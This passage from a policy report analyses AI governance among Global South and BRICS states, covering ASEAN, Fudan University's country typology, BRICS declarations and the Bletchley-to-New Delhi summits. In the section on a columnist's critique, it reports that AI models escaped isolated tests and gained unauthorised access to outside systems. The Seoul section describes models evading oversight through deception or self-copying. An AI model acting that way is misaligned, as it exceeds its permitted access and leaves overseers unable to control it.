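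Cai and Guan think ASEAN could hardly have agreed on anything stricter. Singapore ranks 7th in government AI readiness and Cambodia 118th, and a binding rule would probably fail in the weakest member states. They see voluntary guidance as a common vocabulary that governments can build on. In October 2025, ASEAN leaders also agreed to establish a regional AI safety network. Its value will depend on whether members with few specialists can use Singapore's specialists.

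Singapore is rich and hardly fits the usual idea of the Global South, but it does more frontier safety research than most of its neighbours. It designated a university centre as its AI safety institute in 2024. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, who agreed on the "Singapore Consensus", a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. This makes Singapore a useful meeting place for scientists whose governments distrust each other.

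Singapore's regulator also published guidance on AI agents in January 2026. Under it, companies should limit an agent's access to tools and data and decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. Putin asked for much the same ten months later. Singapore's guidance is voluntary but at least detailed enough for a company to apply.

Chile's Chamber of Deputies passed an AI bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Like the European Union's rules, the bill would sort AI systems by the risk of their use and ban a few practices, such as manipulating people without their knowledge. It mainly aims to protect people's rights, and, as in Brazil's bill, sorting systems by use is poorly suited to frontier models.

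Mexico published a national strategy in 2018, but the next government dropped it. By the end of 2025, legislators had introduced dozens of AI bills but had passed no general AI law. In both countries, frontier safety has been a minor subject at most.

### Fudan University's four types

Cai and Guan sort governments into four main types by both what they can do and what they want.

| Type | Capability | Main priority | Examples |
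|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | AI for farming, health, education and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Flexible regional guidance | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Its own rules, computing power and international influence | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, South Africa, Mexico |
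| External-embedding | Weak | Ready-made rules from the EU, UNESCO or a regional body | Costa Rica, Uruguay, Fiji, Cambodia |

To sort the countries, the researchers first looked at data on infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. They then examined each country's strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships to find its dominant priority. Finally, they compared the two results and allowed for mixed cases. They regard a type as describing current policy, which can change, and treat capability as the main cause because it limits what a government can choose.

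The scheme captures some real differences. India and the UAE both talk about AI sovereignty, for example, but Cai and Guan place India with Brazil among the countries that seek influence over rules, and the UAE with Saudi Arabia among those that mainly invest in data centres. That distinction helps explain why American export terms matter so much in the Gulf.

Cai and Guan's classification is less convincing when checked against their own figures. Uruguay ranks 55th in AI readiness but is classed as having weak capability, while South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th) are in the medium-high group. Egypt is also in that group, with 13 data centres, fewer than Kenya or Nigeria. Cai and Guan reasonably warn that no single indicator is decisive, but they give no weights or cut-off points that would let another researcher repeat the classification. Mexico's entry also shows the risk of relying on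 documents, since the only strategy it lists is the abandoned one from 2018.

China, Russia and Iran are missing from the country table. Cai and Guan treat China as one of three outside powers, with the United States and the EU, although it belongs to BRICS and calls itself a developing country. They work at a Chinese university and prepared the study for the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Their recommendations on computing power and open models fit well with what China offers. This does not discredit the study, in which they also warn that foreign suppliers can lock developing countries into their standards. But including China in their classification would have required them to examine whether Chinese suppliers do the same.

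The scheme's biggest problem for frontier AI is that it defines putting safety first as following European rules on risk and data protection. Cai and Guan write that development-first countries resist "the narrowing of AI governance to frontier model safety", but they quote no government saying so. Kenya is in that group, yet it tests models with Singapore and Britain. South Africa, whose president asked BRICS for independent evaluation and human control, shares a type with Mexico, where the subject hardly comes up. A country's type is therefore a poor predictor of whether it would accept limits on the most capable models.

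## What BRICS has agreed in writing

Brazil, Iran and the UAE have very different AI policies, yet their leaders adopted the same statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They called for human oversight and a prudent approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. But they linked AGI to the dangers of inequality and technological dependence, and did not mention extinction or loss of control. BRICS foreign ministers and leaders addressed AI again in 2026, in much shorter passages.

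### How a BRICS text is made

Officials settle most of the wording of a summit declaration before the leaders arrive. During the year, ministers for areas such as communications, science and labour meet separately and agree on their own texts. The chairing government draws on these texts to draft the declaration. The leaders' personal negotiators, called sherpas, then work through the draft until nobody objects. Only the hardest disputes remain for the last days.

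Reaching agreement takes many meetings. D'Auria, writing for the Brazilian chair, counted more than 200 before the Rio summit. In 2026 India held over 400 meetings and events in 30 cities, according to the Chinese text of the New Delhi Declaration, which Xinhua published as *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026). The Indian figure includes events for businesses and individuals, so the two numbers are not comparable.

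Parliaments and science academies from BRICS countries also issue texts. The academies wrote in INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) that a few countries and firms hold most AI capability and that this deepens the digital divide. Representatives of BRICS parliaments supported equitable access to AI for the Global South in October 2026, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). Neither text binds BRICS leaders, but negotiators can easily accept an idea that so many groups already repeat.

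New and specific ideas are harder to agree on. Suppose one member proposes that developers must test every frontier model for its ability to help with weapons, and publish the results. A second member does not want to reveal anything about its companies, and a third objects to foreigners designing the tests. Negotiators might drop publication, replace "must test" with "take appropriate measures", and add that national law comes first. Every government could accept that version because none would have to change anything.

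BRICS negotiators faced a real case of this in 2026, over the war in the Middle East. In May, India's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) recorded "differing views among some members", and footnotes to the paragraphs on Gaza and the Red Sea noted that a member had reservations. In September the leaders did agree on a joint text. They repeated their "respective national positions", much as they had on Ukraine in Rio, urged everyone to show restraint and called for the protection of civilians.

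BRICS texts are more specific on some other subjects. In the same May document, the foreign ministers called for the World Trade Organization's two-stage system for settling disputes to be restored immediately, and supported negotiations on a legal instrument against an arms race in outer space. The main opponent in both cases, the United States, is outside the group, whereas a detailed rule on frontier AI would also bind China, a member.

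### The Rio statement on AI governance

BRICS leaders issued the *Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at their Rio summit. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, called it their first consensus document on AI governance. In their main declaration from the summit, the leaders highlighted it alongside a text on climate finance. The statement has 21 paragraphs, each with its own heading. The UN comes first, safety nineteenth and AGI twentieth. The leaders gave far more space to markets, data, access and development than to severe harm, though the order of topics may not exactly reflect their priorities.

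BRICS leaders want the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, and wrote that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs". The UN suits most BRICS members because every state has a vote in its General Assembly. The leaders also accepted "complementary roles" for regional and other frameworks. A year later China founded WAICO, its AI cooperation organisation, which looks rather like duplication, but China could cite that phrase to defend it.

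National sovereignty limits what the UN could do under these guidelines. The leaders wrote that global governance must operate under national regulatory frameworks, and they support every country's right to set its own rules and protect its citizens from AI risks. If a UN body found that a model could help novices make a pathogen, it could warn everyone. Each government could ban the model at home, but only the developer's own government could make the company stop offering it altogether.

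On access, the leaders asked for cooperation on "critical components", which would include chips, and for an end to barriers that keep poorer countries from financing AI research. They also warned that technical standards must not become a way to keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. This is the researchers' lock-in argument, and a government could use it against a safety standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet.

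The leaders encourage open-source development and open foundation models "in line with national policies and priorities". Their safety reason is that researchers and developers can scrutinise and audit open systems. This is a real benefit, but the leaders do not mention the risks of open weights that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, acknowledged a year later.

The leaders come closest to covering catastrophic risk in the paragraph on safety, where they say countries should promote innovation and access "while addressing both immediate and long-term risks", and do so in accordance with national policies and security considerations. They did not define either kind of risk, so governments can interpret "long-term risks" to include loss of control over AI or future unemployment.

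The leaders gave more specific examples of misuse, listing fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. These are milder than the examples in the literature on frontier AI, although a computer attack can be severe if it hits a power grid or a hospital. The list omits biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, all of which TC260 had warned about in 2024. The leaders wanted developers to design systems so that people can detect and prevent misuse, but they didn't say who would check that the design works.

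The BRICS leaders asked for independent audits in their paragraph on discrimination, along with standards for assessing that risk. An auditor could examine, for example, whether a bank's software treats women and minorities fairly. The leaders could have asked for the same kind of audit to find out whether a model can assist an attack, but that would probably have been harder to agree on, since the auditor would need access to the developer's most sensitive work.

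The leaders promised a "harmonious human-machine relationship, with ultimate authority and oversight from humans". Taken literally, this rules out a system that people can no longer correct or shut down. It is the best evidence in the statement that BRICS members share a norm against loss of control. But the leaders combined it with transparency and accountability in AI decisions, which suggests they were thinking mainly of ordinary uses, such as software that decides welfare claims. They did not ask developers to show that their models will stop when instructed.

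The guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain". They cover a criminal's use of a model to attack a water company, but not an army's use of the same model to attack an enemy's water company. This exclusion made agreement easier for members with large armed forces, but it left out some of the uses in which a loss of control would be most dangerous.

### "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI"

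The leaders gave AGI its own heading and two sentences. They first called for ethical research and responsible, trustworthy deployment, so that AGI can speed up economic growth, especially in developing countries, and help with pressing economic and social problems. They then warned that AGI "in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence", with serious consequences for sustainable development.

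Eleven governments, most of which have no hope of building AGI soon, thus treated it as worth planning for, when their leaders could have dismissed it as a distraction from present harms or left it out. They also called for prudence in the heading, which suggests they think AGI could cause harm.

But the only dangers the leaders describe come from who owns AGI. The statement does not mention extinction or loss of control, or discuss what an AGI system might do against its owner's wishes. The leaders also do not say what prudence would require. They set no tests, no capability level at which a developer should stop, and no condition for resuming.

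The choice of which danger to address matters because the remedies can conflict. If twenty companies in ten countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa, each built an AGI system, ownership would be much less concentrated, which would ease the leaders' stated worry. But the risk of losing control might grow, because all twenty would have to get their safeguards right while under competitive pressure to hurry. A single cautious developer under international inspection might reduce that risk, but it would create the kind of concentration the leaders warn about.

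Some measures would help with both problems. Outside inspections would make it harder for the leading developers to hide a dangerous model or an abuse of their market position. Sharing the benefits of AGI but not its weights would also reduce inequality without putting the system on thousands of computers. BRICS leaders mentioned neither option, but their two sentences don't rule out either one.

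In September 2025, two months after the Rio summit, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) adopted a statement on AI cooperation at its summit in Tianjin. The SCO is a Eurasian security and economic group, and China, India, Iran and Russia belong to both it and BRICS. In the summit's main declaration, SCO leaders affirmed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. They promised to work together to reduce its risks and make it safer, more reliable and fairer, and they supported a regional AI centre in Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan. That declaration does not mention AGI, so China and Russia probably do not put language like the Rio passage on AGI into every text they negotiate. Brazil, which held the BRICS chair, may have had more to do with that passage.

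### From the May ministers' text to the New Delhi Declaration

The 63-point document that the BRICS foreign ministers issued in May 2026 has only one paragraph on AI. Its heading identifies it as a chair's statement and outcome document, although TV BRICS's *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs adopt joint statement following meeting* presented it as a joint statement. It therefore carries less weight than the Rio text. The AI paragraph has no footnote, so no member recorded a reservation about it, whereas one member did record a reservation about Gaza.

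The ministers began with the "immense opportunity" AI offers for growth and sustainable development. They then listed what international cooperation should achieve: wider access to AI resources, safety, security, inclusiveness, reliability, energy efficiency, science, trustworthy technology, economic growth, social good and the mitigation of potential risks. Much of this list matches the themes of India's AI Impact Summit in February, whose declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, has seven pillars. India held the chair in May and may have reused the summit's vocabulary if it wrote the first draft.

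The ministers also congratulated India on its summit and acknowledged China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. Their paragraph refers to the UN only indirectly, through a commitment to implement the Rio statement, where the UN came first. That commitment also carries over the Rio language on human oversight and AGI without repeating it. The ministers set no deadline and assigned no government or office to report on progress.

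Other paragraphs in the May document cover more immediate harms. The ministers noted that AI creates jobs but can displace workers and increase inequality. They listed deepfakes, cybercrime, hate speech and disinformation as problems for joint action. They encouraged states to consider joining the UN convention against cybercrime, which gives police forces a legal basis for cooperation when, for example, a criminal uses AI to break into a foreign company.

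The passage on AI in the leaders' New Delhi Declaration of 12 September starts almost exactly as the ministers did. Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports that the leaders see "immense opportunities" in AI for growth and sustainable development, and reports nothing else from the declaration on AI. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, published an abridged version, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), with three sentences on AI. After mentioning these opportunities, the leaders call the use of AI for growth and social welfare essential to a fair and prosperous future, especially for the Global South, and recognise the Shanghai conference's contribution to international cooperation.

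A subject missing from an abridged text may still be in the full version. The leaders evidently kept some language on safety, because the Indian columnist Mithun MK (2026) reported in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that they called for access, safety, security and international cooperation. Mithun MK also reported that they recognised the risks of AI but proposed no restraint on frontier development.

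| Subject | Rio leaders, July 2025 | Foreign ministers' AI paragraph, May 2026 | New Delhi leaders, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of AI | Fairer development | Growth and sustainable development | Growth and sustainable development |
| Risks | Immediate and long-term, with examples of misuse | "Potential risks", without examples | Recognised, according to Mithun MK |
| Human oversight | Ultimate human authority | Only through the commitment to the Rio statement | Not in the abridged text |
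| Open source | Encouraged | Only through the commitment to the Rio statement | Not in the abridged text |
| AGI | Prudent approach | Only through the commitment to the Rio statement | Not in the abridged text |
| Forums named | UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | AI meetings in New Delhi and Shanghai | Shanghai conference in the abridged text |

The leaders most likely did not endorse WAICO or the BRICS open-source community that Xi Jinping proposed at the summit. People's Daily printed no endorsement of either in its abridgement, and it is unlikely to have cut one, because it kept several other passages that favour China. These include praise for China's tariff cuts for African countries and its biodiversity fund, and even a sentence in which the leaders merely "note" a Chinese proposal for a digital cooperation network.

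In the Chinese full text, the leaders also expressed concern about the growing danger of nuclear conflict and called for reviving disarmament and arms control, but they did not mention AI in that paragraph. In another paragraph, they listed technological change among the major global challenges, along with an economic downturn and protectionism.

### Proposals that missed the text

President Ramaphosa proposed independent scientific evaluation of AI and mandatory incident reports, the most important idea from the summit that is missing from the accounts of the declaration. The timing largely explains this, since the leaders adopted the declaration on 12 September, at the end of the first day, and he made his proposal on the 13th. South African negotiators may have raised it earlier, but there is no public sign that they did. Its absence therefore does not show that other members rejected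 it.

In Rio, Prime Minister Modi called for global standards to verify the authenticity of digital content, so that people could identify its source. According to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*, he welcomed the leaders' statement on AI in the same speech. That statement was coming out the same day, so it was too late to add his proposal. The leaders had already settled on tools to flag disinformation quickly, media education, and ethical guidelines and regulations, which could include such a standard but do not require one.

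A proposal made in a summit speech has its first real chance of adoption a year later, when negotiators draft the next declaration. Even with India in the chair, the foreign ministers' document of May 2026 mentioned deepfakes but did not include Modi's idea of a global standard for verifying content. Ramaphosa's plan would require much more of the members, so South Africa would probably have to spend 2027 promoting it in the working groups while China holds the chair.

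Summarizing the first day in New Delhi, Modi said the leaders had stressed the Global South's equal part in developing future technologies and the rules for them, according to Business Standard. This demand changed little between Rio and New Delhi because members give up nothing by making it, and those who would have to share influence are mostly outside BRICS.

### Did BRICS ignore the companies' warnings?

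Two days after the leaders adopted their declaration, Mithun MK argued in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer that they had missed an opportunity. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that safety work could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported him. If the people leading AI development wanted it to slow down, Mithun MK argued, governments should have taken notice.

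He based his case on incidents rather than predictions of extinction, about which he thinks scepticism is reasonable. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations outside the company.

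The charge is partly unfair, because the column omits that Ramaphosa raised the developers' warnings with the leaders in New Delhi. The criticism does apply to the text that all members adopted, and there are two main defences of that text.

One defence is that negotiators write declarations over months. The September text on AI opened almost exactly as the May text did, so they had apparently agreed at least that much before OpenAI's disclosure. They could hardly have built a common position on a slowdown in the few days after the companies' leaders called for it. The defence is weaker for the July incidents, because negotiators had about two months to add a sentence on reporting such escapes. The leaders' negotiators were still changing the passage on the Middle East at the last moment, so late changes are possible when a member insists.

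Most members have no frontier developer to restrain, so a call for restraint from them would really be a demand on the United States and China. That is the other defence for not making one, but the lack of developers did not stop members from giving advice on AGI in Rio, and an escaped model could harm them too. Asking for restraint would require little of these governments, though it might annoy Beijing and Washington.

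The simplest explanation for the lack of a sentence on slowing down is that no member proposed one. Even Ramaphosa, who went furthest in New Delhi, did not ask for a slowdown. Any member could have blocked such a sentence, and China would have had more to lose, but there is no public evidence that China or anyone else had to block one.

Mithun MK also does not expect another BRICS declaration to solve the problem, and wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary pause that outsiders can verify. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access to training systems and incident reports, and the agreement would have a fixed review date. To keep a pause from preserving the present hierarchy, he argues, India should also ask for wider access, public computing power and systems in local languages.

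Mithun MK's plan improves on the Rio statement in one technical respect, because governments would agree on specific capabilities that trigger more testing or a temporary halt, instead of arguing about when AGI has arrived. Evaluators can test whether a model breaks into a protected network without help, but they have no agreed test for AGI, and BRICS leaders did not define it. The plan's weakness is political, because India would have to persuade two rivals to accept inspectors, and Mithun MK himself says the Indian government has never publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow.

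## Who signed what at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Six of today's eleven BRICS members endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm from AI at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. BRICS leaders did not mention catastrophe in their later Rio statement on AI. Bletchley was followed by summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Ten of the eleven members endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

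The summits belong to no treaty or UN body. Each host decides whom to invite and publishes the list of names, so a missing name may reflect the host's choice as much as the government's. The official lists show these patterns for BRICS:

| BRICS members | Bletchley Park 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Indonesia, UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
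| Brazil, China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No |
| Russia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran | No | No | No | Yes |
| Total out of eleven | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government convened the summit to find next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It kept the meeting small, with 28 countries and the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists every country represented, so no participant is on record as refusing to endorse it. New Zealand joined the following year.

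The participants wrote that the most capable models pose particular risks, both from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In their strongest sentence, they warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They agreed to study these risks together and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances, but they gave developers no binding duties.

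Of the six BRICS countries on the list, only Brazil, China and India were members at the time. Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda also took part. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports a common criticism that the Global South's representation was "symbolic at best".

The second day of the summit gives this criticism some support. Ten countries and the EU met leading AI companies to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists no BRICS member among them, although Brazil, China and India had joined in the warning a day earlier.

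### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together. Leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second (Yang, 2024, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*). The same ten countries and the EU that made up the Bletchley testing group issued a leaders' statement on safety science. The ministers' group was larger, with 27 countries and the EU.

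The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes severe risk more specifically than the other three summit texts. The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission, which comes close to a definition of loss of control.

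The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. A model might cross such a threshold if it could help a novice complete a step in making a pathogen that novices with only a search engine usually fail. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE endorsed this text, as did Chile, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Brazil and China did not. A South Korean presidential official had said that China would attend the ministers' session, so China probably chose not to sign. It is very unlikely to have objected to the dangers the text named, because its cybersecurity standards committee warned of similar ones four months later. Brazil's reasons are also unknown, and its absence may be less significant than China's.

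Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China and G42 of the UAE, made separate voluntary commitments in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the Paris summit. G42 did so, but Zhipu is not on METR's undated list of developers with such a policy.

### Paris, February 2025

France, which co-chaired the third summit with India, wanted a much larger event and invited ninety countries, according to the Atlantic Council. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares France's plan to the annual UN climate conferences. The name also changed from "safety" summit to "action" summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets "action" as the adoption of AI.

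The AI Action Summit statement (2025) lists access to AI first among its priorities, followed by trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. Its signatories praised the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits on safety, but the only risks they specifically promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", which covers disinformation. The statement does not mention the severe-risk thresholds planned in Seoul.

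The first published list of signatories had 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Brazil and China returned as signatories, and South Africa signed for the first time. Saudi Arabia was not on the list. Egypt and Ethiopia belong to the African Union, but the Commission's signature did not commit them.

The Élysée's French text, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists India, Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria among the nine founders of a new platform for AI in the public interest. The platform is meant to help with data, computing power, audits and skills, so these governments had a practical reason to support the summit. A footnote limits the declaration to civilian AI, as at the earlier summits. Military AI has a separate series of summits, REAIM.

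The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, DW (2025) reported. American delegates had objected to mentions of existential risk, environmental impact and a UN role, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. The final text covers the environment and the UN but leaves out existential risk. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Their reasons differed, so a missing signature alone does not show whether a government wants stronger or weaker wording on safety.

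### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series that a developing country hosted, and tens of thousands of people attended, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The declaration stayed open for endorsement afterwards. By 21 February, 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed it. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported on 24 February that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91. That is still the figure usually cited, but the official list has since grown to 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

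The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) is organised around seven themes, which the Indian hosts called *chakras*. Each theme has at least one voluntary instrument.

| Theme | Voluntary instrument |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on wider access to the basic resources for AI |
| Economic growth and social good | A platform for copying and expanding successful uses of AI |
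| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices |
| Science | A network of research institutions that use AI |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

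The participants "take note of" most of these instruments, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without endorsing its contents. Signing the declaration does not commit a government to act on any of the seven themes.

The Trusted AI Commons could be the most useful instrument for frontier AI safety. If a safety institute contributed a test of whether an AI agent stops when ordered to, a ministry with few specialists could run it on an open-weight model before using the model in public services. Tests for help with biological weapons would be harder to share, because the questions and model answers can be dangerous. The declaration does not require either kind of test.

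The language on risk changed considerably between Bletchley and New Delhi. In 2023 the participants wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of ways to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The similar openings suggest that the drafters adapted the older sentence. The New Delhi version replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and it omits the reference to addressing the risks. The Bletchley sentence also directly followed the warning of catastrophic harm, and the New Delhi text contains no such warning.

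Governments in open conflict with each other accepted this wording, including Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, also endorsed it.

South Africa was the only BRICS member that did not endorse the New Delhi declaration. It has given no known public reason, and it is unlikely to have objected to the emphasis on access, since it had promoted the same idea three months earlier while president of the G20. Nigeria, a BRICS partner that had endorsed the texts of all three earlier summits, also did not endorse the declaration. Four of the ten partner countries did, namely Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

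### Russia's absence until 2026

Russia is on none of the first three lists, while Ukraine is on all four. Britain, South Korea and France, which hosted those three summits, had imposed sanctions on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but India had not. The three hosts may have left Russia out, but neither they nor Russia has given a public explanation that settles the matter. Russia's absence is therefore poor evidence that it rejected the warning about catastrophic harm.

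Russia's endorsement in New Delhi is not much more informative. Russian officials insist that Russia must set the safety requirements for its own models, and nothing in the New Delhi text conflicts with this. The participants promised to respect national sovereignty and did not mention outside testing. Russia might have refused the Seoul statement, in which ministers supported credible external evaluations of frontier models, but no one is known to have asked Russia to sign it.

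### Weaker wording and wider participation

Critics see the summits as a retreat from safety. The European Policy Centre complained that the Paris declaration contained no substantial safety commitments even though the first full International AI Safety Report had just come out. *AI Action Summit* (2025), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, also reported that the Paris summit had sidelined discussion of risks. The criticism applies even more to New Delhi, where the participants named no dangers from frontier models.

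Supporters can answer that far more countries now take part. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley text, seven signed in Paris and twelve endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The number from Latin America and the Caribbean rose from two to thirteen. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the aim of bringing AI resources to everyone "has been accepted by all", according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). On this view, safety is more likely to win wide support if it comes with things most states need, such as skilled officials, reliable infrastructure and systems that work in local languages.

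Both accounts are partly right, but the wider participation does not explain the weaker wording. The Bletchley participants warned of catastrophe and also supported help for developing countries, and ten developing countries accepted much more detailed warnings in Seoul. A declaration can therefore cover both catastrophic risk and development. Getting ninety governments to agree to such a declaration might be harder, particularly since the earlier hosts could choose their guests, but the last two hosts did not publicly test this.

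The United States and France also wanted to discuss subjects other than frontier safety. The American delegation objected to the topic of existential risk in Paris. The United States rejects global governance of AI, but it could accept the New Delhi text, which recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". France had its own commercial interests, and RUSI called the Paris summit a "successful fundraiser".

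India, Indonesia and the UAE endorsed all four texts, though some warned plainly of AI's dangers and others gave no warning. Their signatures show that they could accept a wide range of positions, but not what they would have written themselves. The New Delhi declaration is better evidence of India's priorities, because India hosted the summit and set its themes, but it is weak evidence that Indonesia or the UAE had stopped worrying about the dangers their ministers recognised in Seoul.

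### Quieter work by experts and safety institutes

The International AI Safety Report also began at Bletchley, where the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the science. The report appeared in an interim version before the Seoul summit, a first full edition before Paris and a second before New Delhi. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the final text says. No government has to approve the findings, so a single government cannot remove a passage it dislikes the way it could from a consensus text.

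The six BRICS members that nominated experts for the 2026 edition are the same six that attended the Bletchley summit, probably because Britain originally drew the panel from the countries there. The other five may have no nominees because they were not invited in 2023.

A nomination commits a government to less than a signature does, but it can have more practical value. An Indonesian expert who has read the drafts can tell officials in Jakarta how strong the evidence on biological misuse is and point out where the drafts relied on tests in English. This work continued while the summit declarations covered severe risk less and less.

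The network of AI safety institutes grew out of the Seoul summit. In the Seoul Declaration, published by the UK government, the leaders supported creating or expanding such institutes and linking them. The more detailed *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) again names only the ten countries and the EU. Kenya was the only developing country among the network's founders, and no BRICS country belonged to it.

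This is partly because India and China set up their own bodies only in early 2025, so neither had an obvious one to send. But although their countries are outside the network, the BRICS ministers in Seoul (from India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE) had already endorsed plans to share evaluation datasets and work together on testing guidelines, through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". They also recognised that test methods must take account of different languages and cultures.

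Joining the network would be better evidence of a commitment to frontier AI safety than endorsing another declaration, because members have to provide people who can test models. India has such people at its universities. Members also have to share some of their methods and results with American and British testers, which may be easier for India than for China.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of the CERN laboratory, to lead the preparations.

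The Swiss plan keeps much of India's agenda. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, said in July 2026 that Switzerland wanted to emphasise participation in AI by everyone, including developing countries (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). He also wanted to link rule-making more closely to science and practical uses. On a visit to New Delhi in October, Swiss President Guy Parmelin called India a key partner for the summit and supported fair access to AI's benefits (Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026)).

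The phrase "safe use" brings back the word "safe", which the New Delhi declaration lacked, though it could refer only to whether a chatbot is reliable. The Swiss hosts could take up the severe-risk thresholds that ministers wanted ready for Paris, and ask the countries that joined in New Delhi to help define them. If they leave the subject out, the UAE, which endorsed the Seoul statement, will have the next chance to raise it. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the UAE plans to host in 2028.

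## Civilian AI at the United Nations: resolutions, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

All 193 UN members have a seat in the General Assembly, whereas the hosts of the AI summits chose whom to invite. This makes the UN an obvious forum for governments that object to rules written without them. Since 2024 the Assembly has adopted two resolutions on civilian AI and founded a Scientific Panel and an annual Global Dialogue, without open opposition from any BRICS member. Neither the resolutions nor the new bodies limit what a developer may build.

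### Two resolutions that passed without a vote

The United States led the drafting of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, resolution 78/265, which passed on 21 March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. The Assembly called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would help countries reach the UN's development goals. It encouraged developers to look for risks before release, and asked everyone to stop using systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law.

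China led the drafting of resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors. The Assembly asked for more cooperation on skills, infrastructure and technology, and for a business environment that does not discriminate between countries. China can cite that last request against American export controls.

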